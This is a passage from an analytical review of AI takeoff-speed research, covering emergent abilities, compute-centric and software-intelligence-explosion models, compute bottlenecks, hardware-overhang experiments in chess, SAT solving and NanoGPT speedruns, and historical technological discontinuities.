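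Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether this explains why new skills appear suddenly in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, accuracy stayed near zero or chance as training compute grew, then rose steeply.

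Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often created the effect. A test that requires an exact match gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they measured how far each answer was from the right one, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods. They also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by using similarly harsh scoring.

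Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tests, models performed at chance until their prediction error fell below a threshold, and this pattern remained under smoother scoring. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that extra training on a task made the ability appear in weaker models, which in some cases let them predict its appearance in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

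Schaeffer and his co-authors seem right that a steep curve is poor evidence of a sudden change inside a model. A steep curve can still matter in practice, because a nearly correct sum is of little use to someone who needs a correct one. So a fairly modest new method could have large effects if existing systems were just short of being useful. However, these studies mostly compare models of different sizes and provide little evidence of how often new methods cause such jumps.

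### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), describes a fast change without any single breakthrough. Davidson assumes that capability rises continuously with training compute and work on algorithms. He estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to all of it.

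The answer depends on the gap in effective training compute between those two points and on how fast effective compute grows. With a ten-thousandfold gap, crossing it takes four years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and about three if it grows twentyfold. Davidson's central forecast was about three years, followed by significantly superhuman AI within another year.

The model represents spare hardware as computing power that developers could use for the largest training run but don't yet. At first, that run uses only a small share of the world's suitable chips. As AI starts to do valuable work, investors take notice and developers increase the share, so training compute can grow faster than chip production. Other chips run the finished systems, which help to improve both hardware and software. The research institute Epoch AI wrote the model's code and published *An Interactive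 Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which lets readers change the parameters and see the effect.

A smaller gap or a larger reserve of chips makes the transition sharper. Davidson's model assumes continuity, which rules out the sort of jump Byrnes expects, in which a new kind of AI makes the old relationship between compute and capability irrelevant. The model is therefore better suited to estimating how quickly developers could use up an overhang than to determining whether a discovery could suddenly reveal one.

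### When AI takes over the research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, hold hardware fixed and ask what happens once AI can do all the work of AI researchers. They estimate that a company able to train a leading model in 2025 could then run many copies of it on the same machines, probably hundreds of thousands. In their model, the copies use this overhang left by training to look for better methods.

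In a toy example of this feedback, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the previous one. Efficiency in the example then becomes infinite after eight months.

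Ideas get harder to find in both versions, so progress accelerates only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Eth and Davidson express this with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so the doublings get faster only if r is greater than 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, and software still improves roughly thirtyfold in a little under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the formula reaches infinity in under three months. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to intervene at some point, but don't know how far away they are.

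Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing past gains in efficiency with the growth in research effort. For image recognition, they cite Epoch AI's estimate of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for improvements that these figures omit, such as better ways of using trained models, they put r at around 1 to 4.

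They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 because hardware was growing throughout the period they studied. Researchers could run more experiments each year and look for easy improvements at scales nobody had tried. Neither advantage would continue on fixed hardware. The revised range includes both outcomes, so the evidence does not show whether progress would accelerate.

Another obstacle is that a leading model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson suggest using some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. If methods improve thirtyfold, for instance, developers could finish the next run three times faster and still use ten times as much effective compute. That would slow the feedback but not necessarily stop it.

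### Years of progress in one year

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, turns this argument into a forecast. It was published by Forethought, the research organisation that also published Eth and Davidson's paper. The model starts when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed, and each simulation uses randomly drawn values for four uncertain quantities.

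| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of AI progress left before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect on pace of doubling the number of researchers, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

After each doubling of software, the time for the next doubling changes by a factor of 2^(p × (1/r − 1)). r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. With the median values, the second doubling takes only about 3% less time than the first.

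Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that AI would make at least three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make at least ten. A year of progress is the overall amount AI has recently made per year, half of which they attribute to software and half to extra compute. Since their model holds compute fixed, three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress.

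These results depend heavily on the initial speed-up. Six years of software progress in one year requires an average speed-up of six, and ten years of overall progress in one year requires twenty. In the distribution Davidson and Houlden chose, the speed-up has a 60% chance of starting above six and a 17% chance of starting above twenty. The full model gives similar chances of achieving that progress, 57% and 18%, apparently because simulations in which progress accelerates roughly offset those in which it slows. Feedback matters more over shorter periods. The full model gives a 41% chance of three years of overall progress within four months, while the starting speed alone would give about 21%.

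So the estimates behind the initial speed-up deserve as much attention as r. In one survey, five researchers' estimates of the total effect suggested a tenfold speed-up, while their estimates for each source separately suggested a 28-fold one. A simple economic calculation gave fifteenfold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, eightfold, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

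Their value for r also depends on several judgements. They start from 1.4, the value for image recognition, and double it because better training can make each AI more capable as well as cheaper. They raise it again for improvements made after training, then lower it for fixed hardware and for ideas becoming harder to find, which brings it to 1.2. Without the doubling, the same steps would give about 0.6, and progress would slow down.

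Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It assumes smooth trends and leaves out both a sudden end to progress with current methods and a major paradigm shift to a radically new kind of AI. They think progress thirty times as fast as today's, sustained over a year, would need such a shift.

### The compute bottleneck

Davidson and Houlden assume that enough research labour can always make up for a lack of compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the main objection to this before arguing against it. The objection is that AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, so no matter how many brilliant researchers a laboratory has, they may end up waiting for the same machines.

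Economists often represent such a limit with the formula

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour and α is the weight given to compute. ρ (rho) shows how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If ρ is below zero, each input limits how much progress the other can produce.

If K is 1, α is one half and ρ is −0.2, then L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero as L grows without limit, and Y approaches (½)^(−5) = 32. No amount of labour can make progress more than 32 times as fast. The table shows how much the result depends on ρ.

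| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

Epoch AI used an estimate from US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. With that value, software progress could never become six times as fast, and it would slow down again as ideas got harder to find. The four rows are nearly the same for small increases in labour, so it is hard to tell from ordinary firms' data which one applies to a millionfold increase.

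One of Forethought's replies is that economists typically estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while the model extends the result by several orders of magnitude. Those estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods, firms reorganise production around whatever is plentiful, and ρ moves closer to zero. A factory may need decades to reorganise, but fast AI researchers might find new ways of working within weeks.

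Forethought also argues that the limiting input to research is the number of experiments, and that better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many tests of a given capability on the same chips. The limiting input therefore grows as the software improves, which raises the ceiling in the table.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative, and that fixed hardware allows only a fixed number of those. Forethought responds that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of these large experiments the world could run fell each year because leading training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. This weakens the idea that progress depends strictly on the number of large experiments. It doesn't show that small ones would be enough, since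 researchers were also learning about new scales from the largest runs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour could readily replace compute. When they instead measured compute against the size of leading models, the two were complements, as the bottleneck objection requires. The same data therefore give different answers depending on how the dispute over large experiments is resolved.

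Forethought gives most weight to a different reply, which is that a shortage of compute would stop progress only if it blocked every way of improving AI. Some ways, such as building better software around a trained model, may not need compute-heavy experiments.

Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would allow rapid early progress, perhaps followed by a bottleneck. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

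### Thorstad's doubts about growth

David Thorstad argues that the effort going into better computers has been growing. He cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

Models based on r account for changes in effort, because r compares progress with the growth in effort. The number of researchers grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. That is roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, so r can be well above 1 even when ideas get much harder to find. Eth and Davidson likewise cite estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for AI chips, though they warn that these may be too high.

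Thorstad's other main doubt, that exponential growth in hardware or software need not mean exponential growth in intelligence, is harder to answer. In chess, for example, each doubling of a program's computing power tends to add roughly the same number of rating points. Davidson and Houlden partly allow for this by measuring progress by how many years it would take at the recent rate, without claiming that an AI with a thousand times the effective compute is a thousand times as intelligent. But their estimate of r depends on how much additional research a more capable AI can do, and there is little evidence on that.

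### Spare hardware as physical headroom

Even if software improves quickly, there may not be enough hardware to run the result. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats these as separate questions. He first asks whether an improvement in AI leads to further improvements, using a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic:

R = χ × a ÷ σ.

In this formula, a is the boost that better AI could give to later research, χ is the fraction of that boost that survives testing and use in the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one generation to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Adding researchers or money speeds up progress but does not by itself change R.

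Burtsev then simulates progress towards a fixed limit, placing AGI halfway there and superintelligence at 80%. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. In his "weak" scenario, R briefly rises just above 1 and falls back before AGI, but AGI still arrives after 12.9 years and superintelligence 11.8 years later. With feedback five times as strong, AGI arrives after 4.5 years and superintelligence less than six months later. A scientific breakthrough could also move the limit further away, which would immediately raise R.

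The model represents hardware as "physical headroom", the compute available when software first makes AGI possible, divided by the compute AGI needs. A headroom of 8 means that eight times the necessary compute already exists. In Burtsev's example, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI, and available compute grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, or about 28% annually. The time until there is enough hardware for superintelligence is then ln(100 ÷ headroom) ÷ 0.25 years.

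| Headroom at AGI | Years until hardware is sufficient | Years until superintelligence can run in the weak scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none to spare) | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 10.1 | 11.8 |

These results agree with Burtsev, who finds that hardware causes no delay when headroom is 8 but lengthens the transition when it is 2. When headroom is 0.75, there is too little hardware even for AGI, which arrives a little over a year late.

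Spare hardware matters more when software improves faster. In the weak scenario, a headroom factor of about 5 is enough to avoid a delay. In the fastest scenario, software is ready for superintelligence in less than six months. Hardware grows by only about 12% in that time, so the headroom factor would have to be nearly 90 to avoid a delay. With no headroom, the wait would again be 18.4 years.

A new method can create headroom by reducing the compute that a given capability needs. If it cuts the requirement tenfold, headroom immediately rises tenfold. Hardware growth alone would take about nine years to produce the same increase in this example.

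Burtsev chose the numbers for illustration. Actual computing capacity has been growing much faster than 28% a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes just under four years. The wait without headroom would then be much shorter, but a transition lasting months would still need a large reserve.

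### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues try to test the feedback against current data. In their model, progress on fixed compute accelerates if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- the return to research, meaning how much algorithms improve as research effort grows;
- the increase in research effort from a more capable AI;
- the increase in capability from better algorithms.

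They set the return to research at 1 because they assume algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. With the capability increase of 6.5 ECI points mentioned earlier, progress accelerates if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI companies are to this using a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Models had improved by about 16 ECI points since early 2025, when studies found no clear gain. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the feedback appears to be a little over half as strong as it would need to be.

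Other estimates from the same paper could change the result. In one, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still grows threefold, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and 9% would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point, below either threshold. They also suspect that research effort has recently grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold.

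The feedback is probably getting stronger, because recent improvements in AI have helped researchers more than early ones did. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even if the product rises above 1, the acceleration may be short, because AI could be good at improving one part of the process and poor at improving another. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute. If AI improves one until it needs almost no compute, total efficiency can only double, and further gains must come from the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of short acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and less in designing new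 kinds of model.

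## Experiments that hold the hardware fixed and change the method

Any model of a jump needs an estimate of how much a better method could get out of the same hardware. Nobody can measure this for methods that don't exist yet, but experimenters can measure it for past hardware by running a modern program on an old computer, or on a modern one slowed down to match. If the modern program does better than the programs people had at the time, the old hardware was capable of more than those programs got out of it.

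Such an experiment shows how large an overhang was, but not how suddenly people could have used it, because it compares the beginning and end of a development that may have taken decades.

### Stockfish on a 1994 desktop computer

Chess suits this kind of test because Elo ratings put players of different eras on roughly the same scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them. A conventional chess program looks ahead through possible moves and evaluates the positions it reaches, so its strength depends on how many positions it can examine in the time available.

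Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, imitated old machines by limiting the number of positions that Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, could examine in a game. He ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish and its slowed-down versions, and included some older programs for calibration. Using old benchmarks, he converted the number of positions into processor speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and the speed into a year.

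Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 on 2019 hardware, which ran at around 100,000 MIPS. At 68 MIPS its rating fell to 2,850, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994 runs at 70 MIPS, so a desktop computer using Stockfish's methods could have played at Kasparov's level that year. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat him three years later, was a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips.

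Hippke estimated the overhang at slightly more than ten years at its widest, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. The two figures agree if computers double in speed every 12 to 18 months. He thought his compute estimates were probably within 20% and certainly within 50%, a small error compared with a factor of 100. His dates could be off by up to two years. He also gave every version the same amount of memory, which may be unrealistic for very old machines.

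### The 2021 repetition

MIPS is only a rough guide to how fast a processor plays chess. When Hippke repeated the experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), he instead used the number of positions per second that Stockfish examined on actual processors. He started from a known rating of 3,302 at 17.5 million positions per move, then repeatedly halved the thinking time and had each version play the one with twice as much time.

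| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points lost in the latest halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 8.7 million | 3,288 | 14 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 35 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 175 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 335 |

This time, Hippke found that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 home computer. The programs of the time reached that level on home computers only in about 2006, around nine years later. His earlier version had shown a gap of about fifteen years. He considers the newer figure closer to reality and still puts the largest overhang at about ten years.

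Hippke warned that his match between speeds and years could be wrong by a factor of a few for older machines, so the exact year remains uncertain. He lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 at about 6,200 positions per second. That would already be enough for a rating of nearly 3,000 at 22.5 seconds per move, the time on which his starting rating is based. He also ran Stockfish unchanged, and thought that programmers who adapted it to old processors might gain another factor of a few. The Pentium's speed and the possible gain from adapting Stockfish both suggest that the overhang was, if anything, larger than he estimated.

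### Why the gap shrinks on very slow machines

Stockfish loses only 14 points when its budget is halved from 17.5 million positions per move, but 335 when it is cut from 8,500 to 4,300. A search of millions of positions has probably already found most of what matters, while a search of a few thousand can miss ordinary threats. Clever ways of choosing which moves to examine don't help much when the program barely has time to examine the obvious ones.

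Hippke found a smaller gap between Stockfish and the programs of the day on the 386 computers of the late 1980s than on later machines, because no method can do much on a very slow computer. He guessed that future chess programs would also stay within three orders of magnitude of the old ones on slow hardware. An overhang of this kind builds up only once computers are fast enough for the better method to work.

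Part of the pattern may be specific to Stockfish. Its developers usually test changes in very fast games, which still allow a few million positions per move, and Hippke thinks nobody tunes the program for much smaller budgets. In a similar experiment with another program, Houdini 3, the gain from doubling compute fell below 70 points only above about 4 million positions per move, compared with around 1 million for Stockfish.

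Hippke also tried Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network to judge positions, and it performed worse on slow hardware. It reached about 3,000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium, a level that Stockfish 8 reached with about half the compute. A neural network needs a lot of arithmetic for every position, which old processors do much more slowly than graphics chips. Some old machines also have too little memory to run a large network.

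Hippke noted that if AGI needs special chips or large amounts of fast memory, computers without them can't contribute to the overhang. Any overhang would then have to wait until manufacturers had built enough of the right hardware, however many ordinary processors existed. This limits how far the chess result applies to AI.

### An old program on a new computer

The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked Hippke for the opposite test, with an old program on modern hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke chose Rebel 6, from a line of programs that had been among the strongest between 1980 and 2005. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games against a recent Stockfish on the same machine. Modern hardware clearly didn't make up for the old methods, but because Rebel 6 lost every game, the match couldn't measure how far behind it was.

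A usable measurement came from comparing Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13, released about eight years later. A good home processor of 2021 ran Stockfish roughly eight times as fast as one of 2013, but Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13. At that rate of hardware improvement, processors would take about thirteen years to match the gain that new methods produced in eight.

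With eight times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 rating points, half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on a rating list that covers many programs. In the Stockfish team's own tests, where versions play each other, the gap was 631 points, and the extra compute closed only 30% of it. Hippke concluded that methods explain 50–70% of recent progress in computer chess and hardware the rest. He tested only games of 30 seconds or less but expected similar results in longer ones.

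The difference between 379 and 631 points also matters for his 2021 experiment, because he built his table from games between versions of the same program, which exaggerate differences in strength. The slowed-down versions of Stockfish are therefore probably stronger than the table suggests, which again would make the overhang larger.

### How people used up the chess overhang

Stockfish 8 came out in 2016, so it took more than twenty years to develop the methods that would have made a 1994 desktop computer a match for Kasparov. During that time the best home-computer programs improved fairly steadily, apart from a disputed jump in 2007–2008. The overhang was large, but chess programs never suddenly became a hundred times more efficient.

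People in 1994 also lacked the means to find these methods quickly. Stockfish's developers may play thousands of games to test whether a change helps, which is practical on modern processors but would have been extremely slow on a 486. The old computer could run the finished program, but its owner might not have been able to develop it. Hippke makes a similar distinction for neural networks when he suggests training one on today's machines and then running it on a very old computer.

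Hippke expects future algorithms to make 100 to 1,000 times better use of today's hardware. That is a reasonable guess for chess-like problems, but it is based on one game. Chess has a clear goal and progress that is easy to measure, and he wanted to see whether tasks such as speech and image recognition would give similar results.

### New software against new hardware in logic

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a logical formula and looks for a combination of true and false values that makes the formula true, or proves that there isn't one. Engineers use them to check chip designs, among other things. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran modern solvers on a computer from 1999 and old solvers on a computer from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

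| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The modern solvers solved an average of 94 problems on the old computer, and the old solvers averaged 80 on the new one. Each team had 124 problems that were solved by at least one of its solvers. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. But the difference between the averages is about as large as the spread among the solvers on each team, so it is safer to call the result a tie.

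The table also shows that the new methods helped more on better hardware. On the 1999 computer, replacing old solvers with modern ones raised the average from 53 to 94, a gain of 41 problems. On the 2019 computer, the same replacement raised it from 80 to 191, a gain of 111. The same pattern appeared in chess once computers were fast enough.

The solvers differ in how much they benefit from a faster machine. Twenty years of hardware progress let Grasp solve only three more problems, while siege solved 56 more. MapleSat19, which won a major solver competition in 2019, did best on the new computer but was the weakest of the three modern solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation but suspected, among other things, that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. If so, some progress in methods comes from adapting solvers to new machines and would not have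 helped on older ones.

They also ran solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written to represent different periods. The main advance of the late 1990s was clause learning, in which a solver that reaches a dead end records the reason so that it can avoid similar ones. With the problems prepared in the same way, Knuth's solver from before clause learning solved 4 problems on the 1999 computer, and his clause-learning solver solved 31. On the 2019 computer, they solved 45 and 104. This improvement is closer to the large gain from a single insight that some forecasters expect in AI, although the newer solvers combined clause learning with several other ideas.

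The number of solved problems can't be converted into a speed-up, because a solver that needs 16 minutes gets no more credit than one that needs 16 years. The test also favored the old computer. Fichte and colleagues avoided recent problems that were too large for it, limited every solver to 512 megabytes of memory and left out solvers that split their work among many processors. With fewer restrictions, the 2019 hardware would probably have had a bigger advantage.

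### Training a small GPT-2 in 77 seconds

*Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) is a public competition to train a language model as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Training ends when the model predicts unfamiliar web text as well as a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Under the rules on the project page, contestants can change almost anything except the hardware and the text used for training and testing.

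The starting program, from May 2024, took 45 minutes. By late January 2025 the record was just under 3 minutes, and the winning program needed 0.73 billion tokens (short pieces of text), down from 10 billion for the original. The record stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, it then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds, even though contestants had already made many improvements.

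By June 2026, people had cut the time to 79.7 seconds. Recursive, a company, then announced in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* that its automated research system had produced a faster run. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* gives the new time as 77.5 seconds. That is about 35 times faster than the original program on the same number and type of chips.

Unlike the chess and SAT experiments, this competition documents every intermediate step. None of the first 21 records cut the previous time by more than about a third. One came from Muon, a new optimiser, which is the part of training that controls how the model's internal numbers are adjusted. Muon cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, and other developers later used it in much larger models. The small steps added up quickly, and the time fell by a factor of 8.5 between early October 2024 and late January 2025.

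Most of these improvements came from existing work. METR (2026) classified the 77 records set by March 2026, when the total speed-up was 31-fold. Methods taken directly from papers or software libraries accounted for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for a factor of 3, and ideas invented during the competition for a factor of 1.6. One contestant got a gain of about 30% essentially by switching to a newly released library. The classification relies on one analyst's judgement, with help from an AI program, and includes only ideas that worked.

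The starting program was well behind the best methods of 2024, so contestants could improve it quickly by borrowing those methods. This is a small, real example of a jump on existing hardware, though it depended on research others had already done. The 31-fold gain in under two years therefore overstates the pace of discovery. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach treats it as progress since GPT-2's release in 2019, or about 1.6-fold a year. He estimates that nearly all of the gain came from doing fewer calculations and only a factor of about 1.1 from doing them faster.

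A method that wins this competition may not help with larger models, and the organisers agree that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. They tried the October 2024 program on a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), about twelve times as many as in the competition. Training it to match the performance of the largest GPT-2 cost $233, compared with $576 using the standard program. The program therefore cut the cost by a factor of about 2.5, whereas it had sped up training of the small model by a factor of about 3.5.

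A related contest on nanochat's *Leaderboard* measures how long eight H100s take to outperform the largest GPT-2 on a set of tests. In January 2026, as Willison (2026) records, this took about three hours and cost $73, whereas OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019. OpenAI used older chips, so this 600-fold saving does not measure overhang. Gundlach estimates that the hardware cost of a calculation fell roughly tenfold between 2019 and 2024, which would leave a factor of about 60 for everything else.

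Analysts also disagree about how much more efficiently a GPT-2-level model can be trained now than in 2019 without better hardware. METR cites one estimate that the cost fell about 75-fold and another that the training time fell 707-fold. The higher estimate includes changes that let the same chips work faster, such as less precise arithmetic. Even for a well-documented model, the measured size of an overhang can vary almost tenfold depending on what people count as a method.

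### Which gains depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tested how a method's value changes across a wide range of computers, which the speed records don't show. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

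They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, a type of neural network that was common in language models before transformers. With all the improvements together, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times less. The improvements partly overlap, so a forecaster who multiplies results from separate papers can easily overestimate the total.

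They then trained both kinds of model at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to 2017 compute budgets gives a roughly 77-fold gap. By contrast, the improvements made to transformers after 2017 saved roughly the same percentage of compute at every size they tested.

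A second change whose benefit depends on scale is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. An influential rule from 2020 put too much into model size. This wasted little compute for small models, but the waste grew with the compute budget. By the paper's calculation, correcting the rule improved compute efficiency by a factor of about 3.7 at 2023 compute levels.

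In their reconstruction, all the methods they could account for together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360 at 2023 compute budgets. Moving from LSTMs to an early transformer contributed a factor of 352, and together with the better division of compute it makes up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. They estimate that all methods together cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 100 at very small budgets.

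This makes it hard to measure an overhang with a small experiment. A researcher with one graphics card might find that a new method reduces the compute needed by a factor of eight, while a laboratory using it in an existing data centre could save a factor of hundreds. The jump would then be much larger than the first test suggested. The researcher might also overlook a method entirely, because some methods could do worse than existing ones on small machines but better on large ones, and finding that out would mean risking a lot of compute on a large test.

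Gundlach and colleagues describe progress in methods as long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes in design. Among these experiments, their transformer result is the best evidence that a single change can produce a large gain. However, they compared the transformer with a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012, without later improvements. The transformer's advantage over the best alternative in 2017 was probably smaller than the one they measured.

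The largest estimates also depend on a long extrapolation. The biggest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while the 352-fold figure is for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. A small error in the trend would change the result considerably, and better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. Even if the figure is right, developers in 2017 could not have achieved a 352-fold gain from the transformer on the hardware they were using, because a gain that large appears only with much more training compute.

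## What other technologies show about sudden jumps and pauses

Better methods could have put home chess computers about ten years ahead in the 1990s, but programmers found those methods gradually. Knowing how often any technology leaps ahead of its past trend helps us judge whether AI is likely to be different. Katja Grace and her co-workers tried to find out in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

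### A search through 38 trends

The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, ship sizes and deaths from syphilis. They looked for areas that seemed likely to contain a jump, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty. They then picked measures for which they could find historical data. Because they were looking for jumps, their results give only a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

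The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. They recorded jumps of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred "large". They called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, including 39 of more than a hundred years. Only 20 of the 88 were robust, and 14 of those exceeded a hundred years. These 14 came from ten events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends.

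| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
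| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

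Some of these jumps came from steady progress in a technology that was not yet good enough to set the record. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop until its range reached about 1,600 miles. The first to do so averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross. Grace thinks anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump. A new kind of AI could overtake language models in the same way, after improving for years while it was still worse at everything useful. Forecasters who followed only the best system of any kind would miss that progress.

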